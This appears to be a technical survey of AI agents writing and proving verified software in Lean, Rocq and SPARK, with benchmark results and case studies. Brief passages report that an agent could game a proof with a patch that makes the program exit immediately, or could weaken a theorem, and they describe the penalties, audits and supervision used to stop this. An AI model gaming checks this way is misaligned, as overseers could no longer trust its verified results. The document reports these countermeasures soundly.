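The theorem is true but too narrow for its own induction. The remedy is a lemma, an auxiliary theorem, that covers every running sum:

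```lean
theorem totalFrom_eq (xs : List Nat) :
    ∀ acc, totalFrom acc xs = acc + total xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [totalFrom, total]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    intro acc
    simp only [totalFrom, total]
    rw [ih]
    omega

theorem totals_agree (xs : List Nat) : totalFrom 0 xs = total xs := by
  simp [totalFrom_eq]
```

Now `ih` applies to any running sum, so the replacement succeeds. `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, proves the remaining goal, `acc + x + total xs = acc + (x + total xs)`. The original theorem is the lemma with `acc` set to 0.

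Finding this lemma takes the same kind of insight as finding a loop invariant in SPARK. The invariant of the binary search relates `Low` and `High` to the entries already ruled out, and the lemma relates the running sum to the numbers still to come. GNATprove passes the invariant to a solver, but whoever writes a Lean proof also has to choose the tactics. Some tactics, such as `omega`, act as small solvers, but each must produce a complete proof in basic logical steps for the kernel to check. A bug in `omega` can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

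### Proposing, checking and retrying

For the failed attempt above, Lean reports which tactic failed and shows the goal at that point. The mismatch between `0` and `0 + x` helps the model find the missing lemma. When a SPARK check is unproved, the agent more often has to guess which fact the solver lacked.

An agent can write a whole proof and compile it, or apply one tactic at a time and inspect each new goal. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) gave Claude tools for a strategy they call "compile-first, interactive-fallback". They had designed the tools with Claude, using logs from an earlier experiment. Working without internet access, Claude proved in Rocq 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. It used 141 subagents and 17.7 hours of active computing. The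 loop is the same for proofs about programs.

The checker rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann points out, including one that relies on the plausible nonsense language models are known for inventing. He wrote in December 2025 that getting an invalid proof past the checker is virtually impossible because the checker is itself verified.

His larger argument is about the cost of proofs. Writing them by hand requires PhD-level training, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could do it for real software. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. If models make proofs cheap, he expects programmers to stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

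The argument holds for invalid steps, but the agent can't tell from a rejected proof whether the theorem is hard or false. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls how galling it was to work for hours on a goal and then realise that it was false. An agent can waste time in the same way, though a failed proof can also lead it to a bug.

Langley is nevertheless optimistic, because once the theorem is stated correctly, it hardly matters how the proof goes, so a model's proof can be long, ugly and repetitive. But he notes that a badly organised proof is harder to repair when the code changes, and that a sufficiently complicated one can exhaust the checker's memory. He expects models to make repair less of a problem, since they can redo the work.

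He is less happy with SMT solvers, which he knows from F*, a language that sends its proof obligations to a solver. The solver handles simple cases, but it is easy to write something that keeps it running for hours. Experienced users learn to sense what it can prove, and in his words "you end up serving a complex and fickle god". Many SPARK users will recognise the complaint, although SPARK's time limits stop the solver from running for hours.

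The loop needs more human help on larger tasks. In Galois's account, Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but still needed the practitioner as a "project manager" to guide it through the whole formalisation. In the small example above, `omega` can finish the arithmetic, but somebody has to realise that the theorem needs a more general lemma. A large proof needs many such decisions about what to prove first and in what form. The Anthropic study of October 2026 left far more of those decisions to the model.

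### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took its specifications from existing tests.

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of semi-random inputs in the hope of a crash. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has at least one fuzz harness, a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. For a library that reads data from a stream, a harness might look like this:

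```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  char chunk[64];
  stream *s = stream_open(data, size);
  if (s == NULL) return 0;
  stream_read(s, chunk, 64);
  stream_close(s);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with as many different inputs as it can. The developer hopes that no input will crash it. This is already a precise claim about all inputs, and *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned it into a theorem without a handwritten specification.

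The pipeline first compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds the same checks that OSS-Fuzz uses, called sanitizers, which make the program crash on an invalid memory access or on undefined behaviour instead of carrying on with corrupted data. "Never crashes" thereby becomes a much stronger property than it would be for ordinary C. The pipeline then combines the machine code with a formal description of RISC-V processors and Linux processes, and generates a theorem in Rocq. In outline, it is:

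$$\forall\, d.\quad \mathrm{size}(d) < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \;\to\; \text{the program terminates normally on input } d$$

The full theorem also covers every response the modelled operating system could give and every possible layout of memory. "Terminates normally" excludes memory errors, failed assertions and endless loops. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it means regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof. Claude writes the proof, and the Rocq kernel checks it.

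The result resembles SPARK's Silver level, which is the absence of run-time errors, but it covers existing C and C++ code that developers wrote without proofs in mind, and it requires no added annotations. Some harnesses also check that the code computes the right result. For example, a harness can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original for every input within the limit.

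The theorems cover only programs that run in a single thread and are statically linked, meaning that they contain their own copy of every library function they use. Many real programs load shared libraries while running or do several things at once. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, also lists misbehaving hardware as a remaining risk.

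Within those limits, Claude produced accepted proofs for 239 entry points, each a separate harness, in the 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. That is 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof, but most of the theorems Claude proved only rule out crashes, whereas the seL4 team proved that an operating-system kernel does what its specification requires.

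Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, but outsiders do not have to trust the company about all of them. Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore found public proofs for 32 of the libraries, and anyone with enough computing power can check those with the Rocq kernel.

### Bugs and patches

If a library has a bug that the harness can trigger, the theorem is false and no proof exists. Claude found hundreds of such bugs while working on the proofs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because large inputs are slow to run. A proof covers large inputs too. OpenNET reports that the bugs included logic errors and a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

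When Claude finds a bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then compiles the patched version and generates a new theorem for Claude to prove. Claude could cheat with a patch that makes the program exit immediately, since such a program never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. The proof applies to the patched version, so users of the original library benefit only once its maintainers adopt the changes.

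### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

cJSON is a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. The proof for its harness covered 391 lines of cJSON's C code and ran to about 630,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C. The seL4 proof needed 23. But only about a tenth of the cJSON proof concerned cJSON itself.

The rest was about everything else in the program. The program is statically linked, so it includes the standard functions that cJSON calls, and the theorem covers the whole program. To read a number such as 3.14, cJSON calls `strtod`, which converts text into the processor's format for fractions. To store what it has read, it calls a memory allocator, which keeps track of every block of memory in use. A prover that works on source code would normally assume that these functions behave as documented, but Claude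 also had to prove that they don't crash.

The proof also deals with machine instructions, and a program has far more of those than lines of C. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. By that measure, the proofs are not much wordier than seL4's.

Machine code is also hard to reason about. In C, a variable has a name and a type, and a function has a beginning and an end. After compilation, a variable may move between registers and memory, and an array is just a range of addresses. For every write to memory, the proof must show that unrelated data stays the same. In SPARK, the ban on aliasing provides much of this guarantee. The sanitizers add instructions that the proof must also cover. Even the tenth of the proof that concerns cJSON has about 160 lines for each line of C.

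Repetition probably accounts for much of the 180 million lines. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared dependencies among future improvements, which suggests that Claude proved facts about the same standard functions many times. A model has less reason than a person to avoid this repetition, especially when nobody will read the result.

Working on machine code has two advantages that may justify the extra length. The compiler doesn't have to be correct, because the proof is about the code it produced, and the method works for any language that compiles to the same processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives both reasons for a similar project at two security companies. The companies chose x86, the design used in most PCs and servers, which is much more common than RISC-V but notably harder to describe formally. In October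 2026 they released a proof covering a Linux process that runs one statically linked program from start to finish.

### One sequence of calls

Using fuzz harnesses as specifications made the study possible but also limits its results, because a fuzz harness is a poor specification of a library. For example, the harness for the stream library opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. A proof about this harness covers every input up to the limit, but no other way of using the library.

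Lim and colleagues construct an example in which this matters. The reading function in their small library should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but the programmer based the limit on the size of the whole stream. On the first read the two numbers are equal, so the harness never crashes and its theorem is true. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, but a program that asks a 64-byte stream for 40 bytes twice will copy 16 bytes from beyond the end on the second read.

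They then measured how much of each real library the harnesses use. Across 29 libraries with public proofs, the harnesses called on average 22.1% of the public functions. For cJSON the figure was 6.5%, and for pupnp, a networking library, it was 0.8%. This measure overstates coverage, because it counts a function as covered even if the harness calls it only once and in only one way. Claude therefore verified 239 ways of using the 123 libraries, not the libraries in full, and for many libraries those are a small part of what other programs do.

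Lim and colleagues instead propose verification harnesses. A harness treats its input as a list of instructions, for example to open a stream, read 40 bytes, read 40 more and close it. It skips any call that the library's documentation forbids, such as reading from a closed stream. Every input therefore corresponds to a legitimate program, and a proof about all inputs covers all such programs. AI agents wrote the harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed every harness by hand. On average, the harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 public functions, because the harnesses would have been too large to review properly.

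Nobody has yet shown that agents can complete the proofs for these harnesses, which the researchers released as open challenges. When the sequence of calls is fixed, a prover can start from a freshly initialised library and follow the program from one call to the next. A verification harness allows sequences of any length, so the prover needs an invariant that every permitted call preserves. For the stream library, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end. This is the same kind of generalisation as going from a running sum of 0 to any running sum, but for real libraries the invariant may have to describe linked structures in memory and which part of the program owns each buffer. Lim and colleagues think that agents may need to recover structure from the source code to find such invariants, and that the original study probably didn't need this step. The 180 million lines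 are therefore weaker evidence that agents can find invariants than one might expect from so large a number.

### Proving what a program does

Other projects have tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. In lean-zip, ten AI agents wrote an implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean and proved it correct. Because Lean is also a programming language, the program and its proof can share one language, as in the example with `total`, and the agents needed no description of a processor. The central theorem is about a round trip:

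$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d$$

This guarantees that no data is lost, but it would also hold for a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. Proving that the output is in zlib format therefore requires a separate specification of the format. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's study includes such a case, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, written in C by people, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format.

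*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing lean-zip. The faulty code was in the Lean runtime, which provides basic services to every compiled Lean program and is not covered by the lean-zip proofs. The theorem was still true of the program as Lean defines it. RISC-V proofs cover the equivalent code because it is part of the machine code they analyse. This coverage is one benefit of those extra lines.

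For existing software in a language other than Lean, an agent can also translate the source code into Lean and prove theorems about the translation. Andrews and Zhang (2026) did this in *Formalizing CPython* for the program that runs most Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 copied the program's C functions into Lean line by line, including details such as unsigned numbers that wrap around after reaching $2^{64}-1$. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then reviewed the work.

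By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed the review, and the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and covered about 16% of CPython. Trying to state exactly what each function does in unusual cases also led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The proofs are about the Lean copies, and only testing and review connect those copies to the C code that people run.

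In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google verified the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messenger's protocol, against an ambitious specification. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of agents then searched for proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by changing the theorem. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

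The theorems cover properties that testing for crashes can't reveal, such as forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents proved the theorems for libsignal's code without patching it.

Those 26,000 lines are a small fraction of the whole, but they are still a lot to read and require expertise in both cryptography and Lean. In *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library in C intended for Bitcoin, the developer tried to make this kind of review easier. Language models, guided by humans, wrote most of the Rocq proofs, which establish that the C code matches a specification and that the scheme in the specification is secure. Reviewers can skip the proofs, but they have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the theorem gives a useful bound on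 an attacker's chances. The developer wrote them a tutorial that assumes no knowledge of Rocq.

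## How often do models succeed at verified-programming benchmarks?

By late 2026, coding agents could solve more than 90% of the tasks in several benchmarks where they only had to complete a proof in existing code. When they had to write both the program and its proof for a harder problem, they failed about half the time or more. Most of this evidence is about Dafny, Verus and Lean. There is much less evidence about SPARK, and it comes mainly from an academic test with 71 cases and one programmer's set of 26 tasks.

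### Restoring deleted annotations

The academic test used Marmaragan, a tool that Cramer and McIntyre describe in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*. They took 16 programs that GNATprove could already verify and deleted loop invariants and assertions from them in five ways. A deletion became a test case only if GNATprove could no longer prove the program. Marmaragan then prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, to add whatever the proof needed without changing the code itself. A case counted as solved only if GNATprove proved everything.

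GPT-4o solved 36 of the 71 cases, or 50.7%. That figure combines five experiments, each allowing up to 12 attempts per case, so some cases had 60 attempts. The experiments differed in how they divided the 12 attempts between fresh answers and retries, in which the model saw its failed attempt and GNATprove's messages. In the best single experiments, the model solved 24 cases, or 34%. One of these allowed six fresh answers and one retry of each, and the model solved 26 cases when Cramer and McIntyre repeated it. With 12 fresh answers and no retries, it solved 20. Some feedback therefore seems to help, but the differences are small, and chance could explain much of them.

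The kind of annotation mattered more:

| Deleted annotations | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| One assertion | 7 of 7 |
| The last invariant of one loop | 14 of 22 |
| The last invariant of every loop | 6 of 12 |
| All annotations in the program body | 5 of 14 |
| All annotations in one loop | 4 of 16 |

An invariant is harder for the model to write than an assertion, which only has to help the solver at one point in the program. Cases with one emptied loop were harder than cases with a whole program emptied. Cramer and McIntyre emptied single loops only if they had at least two invariants, and one program could supply several such cases, so difficult loops probably made up a larger share of the single-loop cases.

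GPT-4o could have seen some of the original programs during training, but five of them, from a tool for analysing formal arguments, appeared online only after its training data ended. The model solved 16 of the 36 cases from those five programs and 20 of the 35 cases from the others, so memorization can't explain most of its success.

### Writing the program as well

Marmaragan started from correct code with a complete contract, whereas *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the specification. The paper uses "vericoding" to mean writing verified code from a formal specification. In vibe coding, a model writes code from an informal description, without a proof that the code is correct.

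The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The problems come from programming exercises, the documentation of the Python library NumPy, and earlier verification benchmarks. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. In one task, the model has to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The postcondition requires the result to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two inputs.

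For each task, the model wrote an implementation and the annotations or proof. If the verifier rejected them, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. It could also change its program to make the proof easier. A script rejected submissions that used known ways of cheating.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
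|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

No single model would achieve the rates in the last column, which are the ones people usually quote. Some successes were also easier than they look. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The models wrote implementations easily and had most of their difficulty with the proofs.

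### How much of the gap comes from the prover?

Verus relies on a solver just as Dafny does, but its scores are closer to Lean's than to Dafny's, so the table doesn't clearly show that automated provers make a model's job much easier.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several other causes. Dafny's integers are unbounded, but Verus programs use Rust's machine integers, so the model must also prove that nothing overflows. The translations often confused Verus's mathematical types with its machine types. Verus is also newer than Dafny and has less code for models to learn from. The Lean code that models had trained on was mostly mathematics. Five error reports also give a model little feedback in Lean, where a person normally sees the new goal after every tactic.

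The tasks also differed. In one group of about 600 tasks based on NumPy, the Lean versions used a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs. All nine models together solved only 7.6% of these, compared with 56% of the Verus versions. Without this group, the combined scores are about 33% for Lean, 40% for Verus and 84% for Dafny. Lean then trails Verus by seven percentage points instead of 17, and Dafny still leads both.

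Another group came from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The models together solved 93% of these in Dafny and 8% in Lean. The Lean specifications came from a separate benchmark, CLEVER. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) later judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. A faulty specification doesn't always make a task harder, but with about half of them wrong, the 8% is poor evidence about Lean.

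*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three languages more fairly, using 77 textbook algorithms, such as red-black trees and shortest paths in graphs, with matching specifications written by experts in each language. These are harder than most vericoding tasks because correctness depends on properties of a whole data structure. A solution had to pass the verifier, and a language model also had to judge that it implemented the requested algorithm, since a slow sort could meet the specification for a fast one.

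| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Dafny still leads when the specifications match, so differences between tasks can't fully explain its lead. Whether Verus or Lean ranks higher depends on the model.

Zhao and colleagues also examined how Gemini 3 Flash failed. In Dafny, it corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds because the model had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent lemmas or misapplied real ones.

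A solver therefore helps mainly when the language is simple enough for the model to work on the logic. Scarce training data can't explain the pattern alone, since Dafny is scarce too. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, against 400 million Python files. Lean may also be at some disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues sometimes had to write the aligned specifications in a style that doesn't suit it.

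These results suggest that models' scores on Dafny may not predict their scores on SPARK well. Both languages rely on solvers, but SPARK, like Verus, has bounded integers and an ownership rule for pointers, so a model has more to prove and more rules to follow.

### Scores from newer agents

The original CLEVER study reported one complete success in 161 tasks. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, agents succeeded on up to 59 tasks by the same criterion, and they succeeded on up to 96.2% of entries with sound specifications. These agents used better models than those in the original study and had tools for searching Lean's libraries.

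Lean has also caught up on harder problems. In *P³* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues gave agents the AlgoVeri problems in Lean, with up to $30 and three hours for each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.0%, close to GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Dafny a few months earlier, and 48.1% when it had to plan the program and its proof together before writing code. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the maximum of the rest, or by working through the list and remembering the largest number so far. The second program needs the same kind of generalised lemma as `totalFrom`. An agent that plans the program and proof together can avoid that lemma by choosing the first program.

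The Lean score matches the Dafny score only because newer agents with larger budgets produced it. Li and colleagues did not test those agents on Dafny or Verus, where scores might also have risen. Their own benchmark, based on 108 real software libraries, requires several functions to work correctly together. It was much harder, with a best score of 22.2%.

Agents do far better when the program and the theorem already exist. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested them on 100 proofs from Lean software projects. Without special proving tools, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 for $135 in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 for $69. The software that runs the model also mattered a lot. At the same effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks through OpenAI's Codex but only 67 through OpenCode, another coding tool.

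Verus scores are similar on this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.9% on a benchmark of 849 proofs from real Rust projects, at an average of $13.65 each, but each task came with the statements of the lemmas from the original proof. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) measured how much that help mattered by removing it in stages. One function in their benchmark checks that a list is in ascending order and contains no value more than twice. Its original proof relies on 17 lemmas, and they turned it into 24 tasks, ranging from one where the agent has to prove a single missing lemma to one where all the lemmas have been removed.

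With a limit of $5 per attempt, the best agent could solve the hardest task for 52 of 60 functions and theorems. Most of those depended on only a few lemmas, however. The failures were concentrated in the few with long chains of lemmas, which supplied most of the tasks because every stage counted as a separate task. Silva and colleagues estimated that the agent could reliably solve 35% of all tasks. When GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it rarely rediscovered the original lemmas and usually found another way to divide up the proof.

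In Dafny too, models do better at restoring annotations than at writing programs. On DafnyBench, where the model must restore deleted annotations, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the study by Bursuc and colleagues. Breen and colleagues, who work at Axiomatic AI, then reported 92.7% for the company's agent. The agent solved 56.4% of their 250 new competition problems, for which it had to write the program as well. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of these problems with a single attempt and no feedback.

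Many of those verified programs were too slow to use in a competition. The agent verified 75 of the 100 easy problems, but only 32 of the 75 programs passed the original tests after translation to Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory. Six of the 52 verified programs for medium problems passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer. The translation to Python accounts for some of the slowness, but the specifications also did not limit running time, so the agent could choose a slow algorithm that was easy to prove correct.

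### Twenty-six tasks in SPARK

The vericoding benchmark left out SPARK, so in 2026 an Ada programmer submitted a SPARK track and described the results in a forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*. The track has 26 specifications translated from the Dafny tasks, each with a reference solution supplied by the programmer. GNATprove proved all 387 of the solutions' obligations at proof level 2, so every task has at least one solution that GNATprove accepts.

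The programmer tested Qwen3-Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The model had five attempts at each of the 26 tasks and received GNATprove's messages after each failure, but it solved none of them. It wrote a sound loop invariant in 22 cases, but every program failed because it lacked an array initialisation.

This function, which uses the `Table` type from the binary search and replaces negative numbers with 0, shows how that can happen:

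```ada
function Without_Negatives (T : Table) return Table is
   R : Table (T'Range);
begin
   for I in T'Range loop
      R (I) := Integer'Max (T (I), 0);
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all J in T'First .. I => R (J) = Integer'Max (T (J), 0));
   end loop;
   return R;
end Without_Negatives;
```

The code is correct and the invariant is true. But flow analysis treats `R` as a single variable, and in the middle of the loop only part of it has a value. The invariant already reads `R`, so GNATprove reports that it might not be initialised. The usual remedy is to fill the array when declaring it:

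```ada
   R : Table (T'Range) := (others => 0);
```

Dafny accepts the equivalent loop without this step, so a model that has learned to write Dafny would have no reason to include it.

The programmer then gave the model a short prose description of the idiom and improved the description over several rounds without editing the model's code. The model solved 25 of the 26 tasks. With the description frozen and one attempt per task, it solved 19.

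According to the post, four of the six extra successes behind the higher score depended on prose that the programmer had written for earlier work. Four tasks closely resembled ones that had already shaped the description, and without them the scores are 21 of 22 with the improving description and 15 of 22 with the frozen one. The remaining failure, finding the index of the largest element, was solved only after somebody had read a correct answer, so the programmer did not count it as a success.

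The model's score of 15 out of 22 (68%) is the best estimate of how it would do on similar new tasks, though 22 tasks are too few to make that estimate very precise. The tasks are also fairly easy. According to the post, nine frontier models average 79.9% on the same 26 tasks in Dafny, while the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested average about 54% on the full Dafny set.

Even so, the score of zero is a misleading measure of the model's ability to reason about loops, since it wrote sound invariants for most of the tasks. A sound invariant can still be too weak to finish a proof, but the 19 successes suggest that many of these were strong enough. The model lacked one SPARK convention, which it did not learn from five rounds of GNATprove's messages. Some of the Verus failures in AlgoVeri may have a similar cause, since the model spent so many rounds on syntax and types. A team that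 uses SPARK can write down such conventions once and give them to its agents with every task. Inventing the lemmas for a long proof, as in the Verus tests, is harder, and these 26 small tasks barely test it.

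## What have AI agents built and proved in SPARK?

By late 2026, AI agents had written and proved SPARK code for encryption, secure network protocols, a rover's position estimator and a notes server for other agents. For most of this code, the agents proved only the absence of run-time errors. They proved functional correctness mainly for algorithms with a precise mathematical definition, such as AES encryption.

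Most of the evidence comes from two companies. Philipp, who wrote the main study, works at the German security company secunet. AdaCore wrote the other accounts and sells the tools they describe.

### From a standard to a proved package

For each module, Philipp gave an agent a description in ordinary language or a published standard, such as the document that defines a network protocol. The agent then worked through these steps:

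1. Write tests that can run.
2. Write the package's interface, with narrow numeric types and a contract for each subprogram.
3. Write the body, with loop invariants, assertions and ghost code.
4. Compile the code and run the tests.
5. Run GNATprove.
6. Classify each unproved check, repair the cause and run GNATprove again.

The classification has five categories: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing frame condition, and a limitation of the prover. A frame condition specifies what a piece of code leaves unchanged. For example, when a loop fills an array from left to right, the prover may need a frame condition stating that each pass leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

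The agent had to try cheap repairs before giving the solvers more time. Suppose it has written this function for a network protocol:

```ada
function Packet_Size (Header, Payload : Natural) return Natural is
  (Header + Payload);
```

GNATprove can't prove that the sum fits, because each number could be as large as 2,147,483,647. More solver time won't help, since the formula is false. The cheapest repair is to declare how large the two parts of a packet can be:

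```ada
subtype Header_Length  is Natural range 0 .. 64;
subtype Payload_Length is Natural range 0 .. 65_535;

function Packet_Size
  (Header : Header_Length; Payload : Payload_Length) return Natural is
  (Header + Payload);
```

The sum is now at most 65,599, and the check passes without a precondition. If tighter types were not enough, the agent could strengthen postconditions, make preconditions more precise, or add invariants and ghost lemmas. It raised the proof level only after these steps.

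Philipp added three kinds of automatic check for properties the contracts did not cover. Known-answer tests compare the program's output with official examples, such as those from the US standards institute NIST. Interoperability tests connect the program to independent software, such as OpenSSL or OpenSSH. Timing tests check for code whose running time depends on a secret, because an attacker who measures the time could learn something about the key. Philipp turned the timing tests into a pass-or-fail check so the agent could respond to them as it did to GNATprove.

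### The agents and their supervisor

Philipp used two agents, first GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and then Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. He switched mainly to reduce costs and noticed no change in the quality of the work. The agents did not do the same modules under the same conditions, so this is weak evidence about which is better at SPARK.

Both agents relied on a skill, a reusable instruction file that an agent loads before starting work. The file contained rules for writing provable SPARK, worked examples and a guide to diagnosing failed proofs. Its first version was based on a report written by an AI research tool. After each project, the agent added what it had learned, so later projects started with better instructions. The SPARK benchmark track shows how much such instructions can matter.

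A human supervisor chose the architecture, gave high-level hints and picked among options the agent proposed. The supervisor reviewed specifications and watched for attempts to evade the checks, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. The agents produced several of the later modules in a single, largely unattended run.

Under this division of labour, the agents did much more than GPT-4o did in Marmaragan, where it only had to restore annotations in finished programs. The agents also wrote the specifications against which GNATprove checked their code, so the supervisor's review was the main protection against specifications that did not match the standard.

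### What the proofs cover

The whole collection has 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 of its obligations. A person wrote one part of it, a hash map (a data structure for looking up values by key), along with the map's contracts. The agents wrote the rest, which has 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

The proofs vary greatly in strength:

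| Component | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions | Functional correctness | Known-answer tests |
| AES encryption | Functional correctness | Known-answer and timing tests |
| X25519 key exchange and Ed25519 signatures | Functional correctness for X25519 | Known-answer and timing tests |
| Hash map (human-written) | Functional correctness | Unit tests |
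| Post-quantum certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing; absence of run-time errors for code that handles signatures | Unit tests; use over TLS |
| LMS/HSS post-quantum signatures | Absence of run-time errors; one signing round trip | Known-answer tests; reference implementations |
| XMSS post-quantum signatures | Absence of run-time errors | Known-answer tests; reference implementations |
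| ML-DSA post-quantum signatures | Absence of run-time errors | Known-answer tests |
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM post-quantum key exchange | Absence of run-time errors | Known-answer and timing tests |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | Absence of run-time errors | Connection to strongSwan |
| TLS 1.3 and a Matrix chat client | Absence of run-time errors | Known-answer tests; connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
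| SSH transport | Absence of run-time errors | Connection to OpenSSH |

One of the stronger proofs covers X25519, which two parties use to agree on a secret key. Its arithmetic is modulo $2^{255}-19$. Numbers that large do not fit in one machine word, so a fast implementation splits each one into pieces and carries digits between them. The ghost model treats each number as a single mathematical value. GNATprove proved that the implementation's main loop, known as a Montgomery ladder, computes the scalar multiplication defined in the model. A forgotten carry would make that proof fail, even if it affected only a few of the possible inputs.

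The agents proved functional correctness for the hash functions, AES and X25519 because, Philipp writes, their mathematics is simple enough to model. For the post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, GNATprove mostly proved only that the code cannot raise a run-time error. An ML-KEM implementation that gave everyone the same key could pass that proof. The known-answer tests would reject it, but they cover only the inputs in the official examples.

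GNATprove proved slightly more about LMS/HSS, namely that the first signature made with a new key passes verification. The theorem would also hold for a verifier that accepted every signature, so it has the same kind of gap as the compression round-trip theorem in lean-zip.

None of the protocol implementations has a proof that it follows its protocol or that the protocol is secure. Philipp calls the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix software proof-of-concept prototypes. Interoperability tests supplied most of the evidence that the messages were correct. In the SSH code, these tests found a key-derivation error that none of the proofs had detected.

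The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much GNATprove established. The hash map has almost three obligations per line, while the TLS and Matrix code has about one for every four lines. The cryptographic library accounts for 43% of the code and 71% of the obligations, but it mixes hash functions proved functionally correct with post-quantum schemes that have much weaker proofs. The line count also includes some Ada that GNATprove didn't analyse, such as the code that opens network connections.

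Many of the components run together as a secure chat client. It has its own network and graphics software and runs on Muen, a small separation kernel, without a general-purpose operating system. The agents had to make many proved packages work together, which no single benchmark task requires. Philipp points out that the deciding checks on such a system are often human judgments, such as whether the interface feels smooth. He also found the code reviewable but not always clean. For example, an agent copied the FrodoKEM logic for each parameter size when one generic version would have been enough.

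### Translating a drone service from C++

AdaCore's first detailed account, *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), describes a failure. Tony Aiello, who manages the SPARK Pro product, asked an agent to translate part of OpenUxAS into SPARK. OpenUxAS is a US Air Force research platform, written in C++, for coordinating several drones. AdaCore staff had previously translated some of its services by hand.

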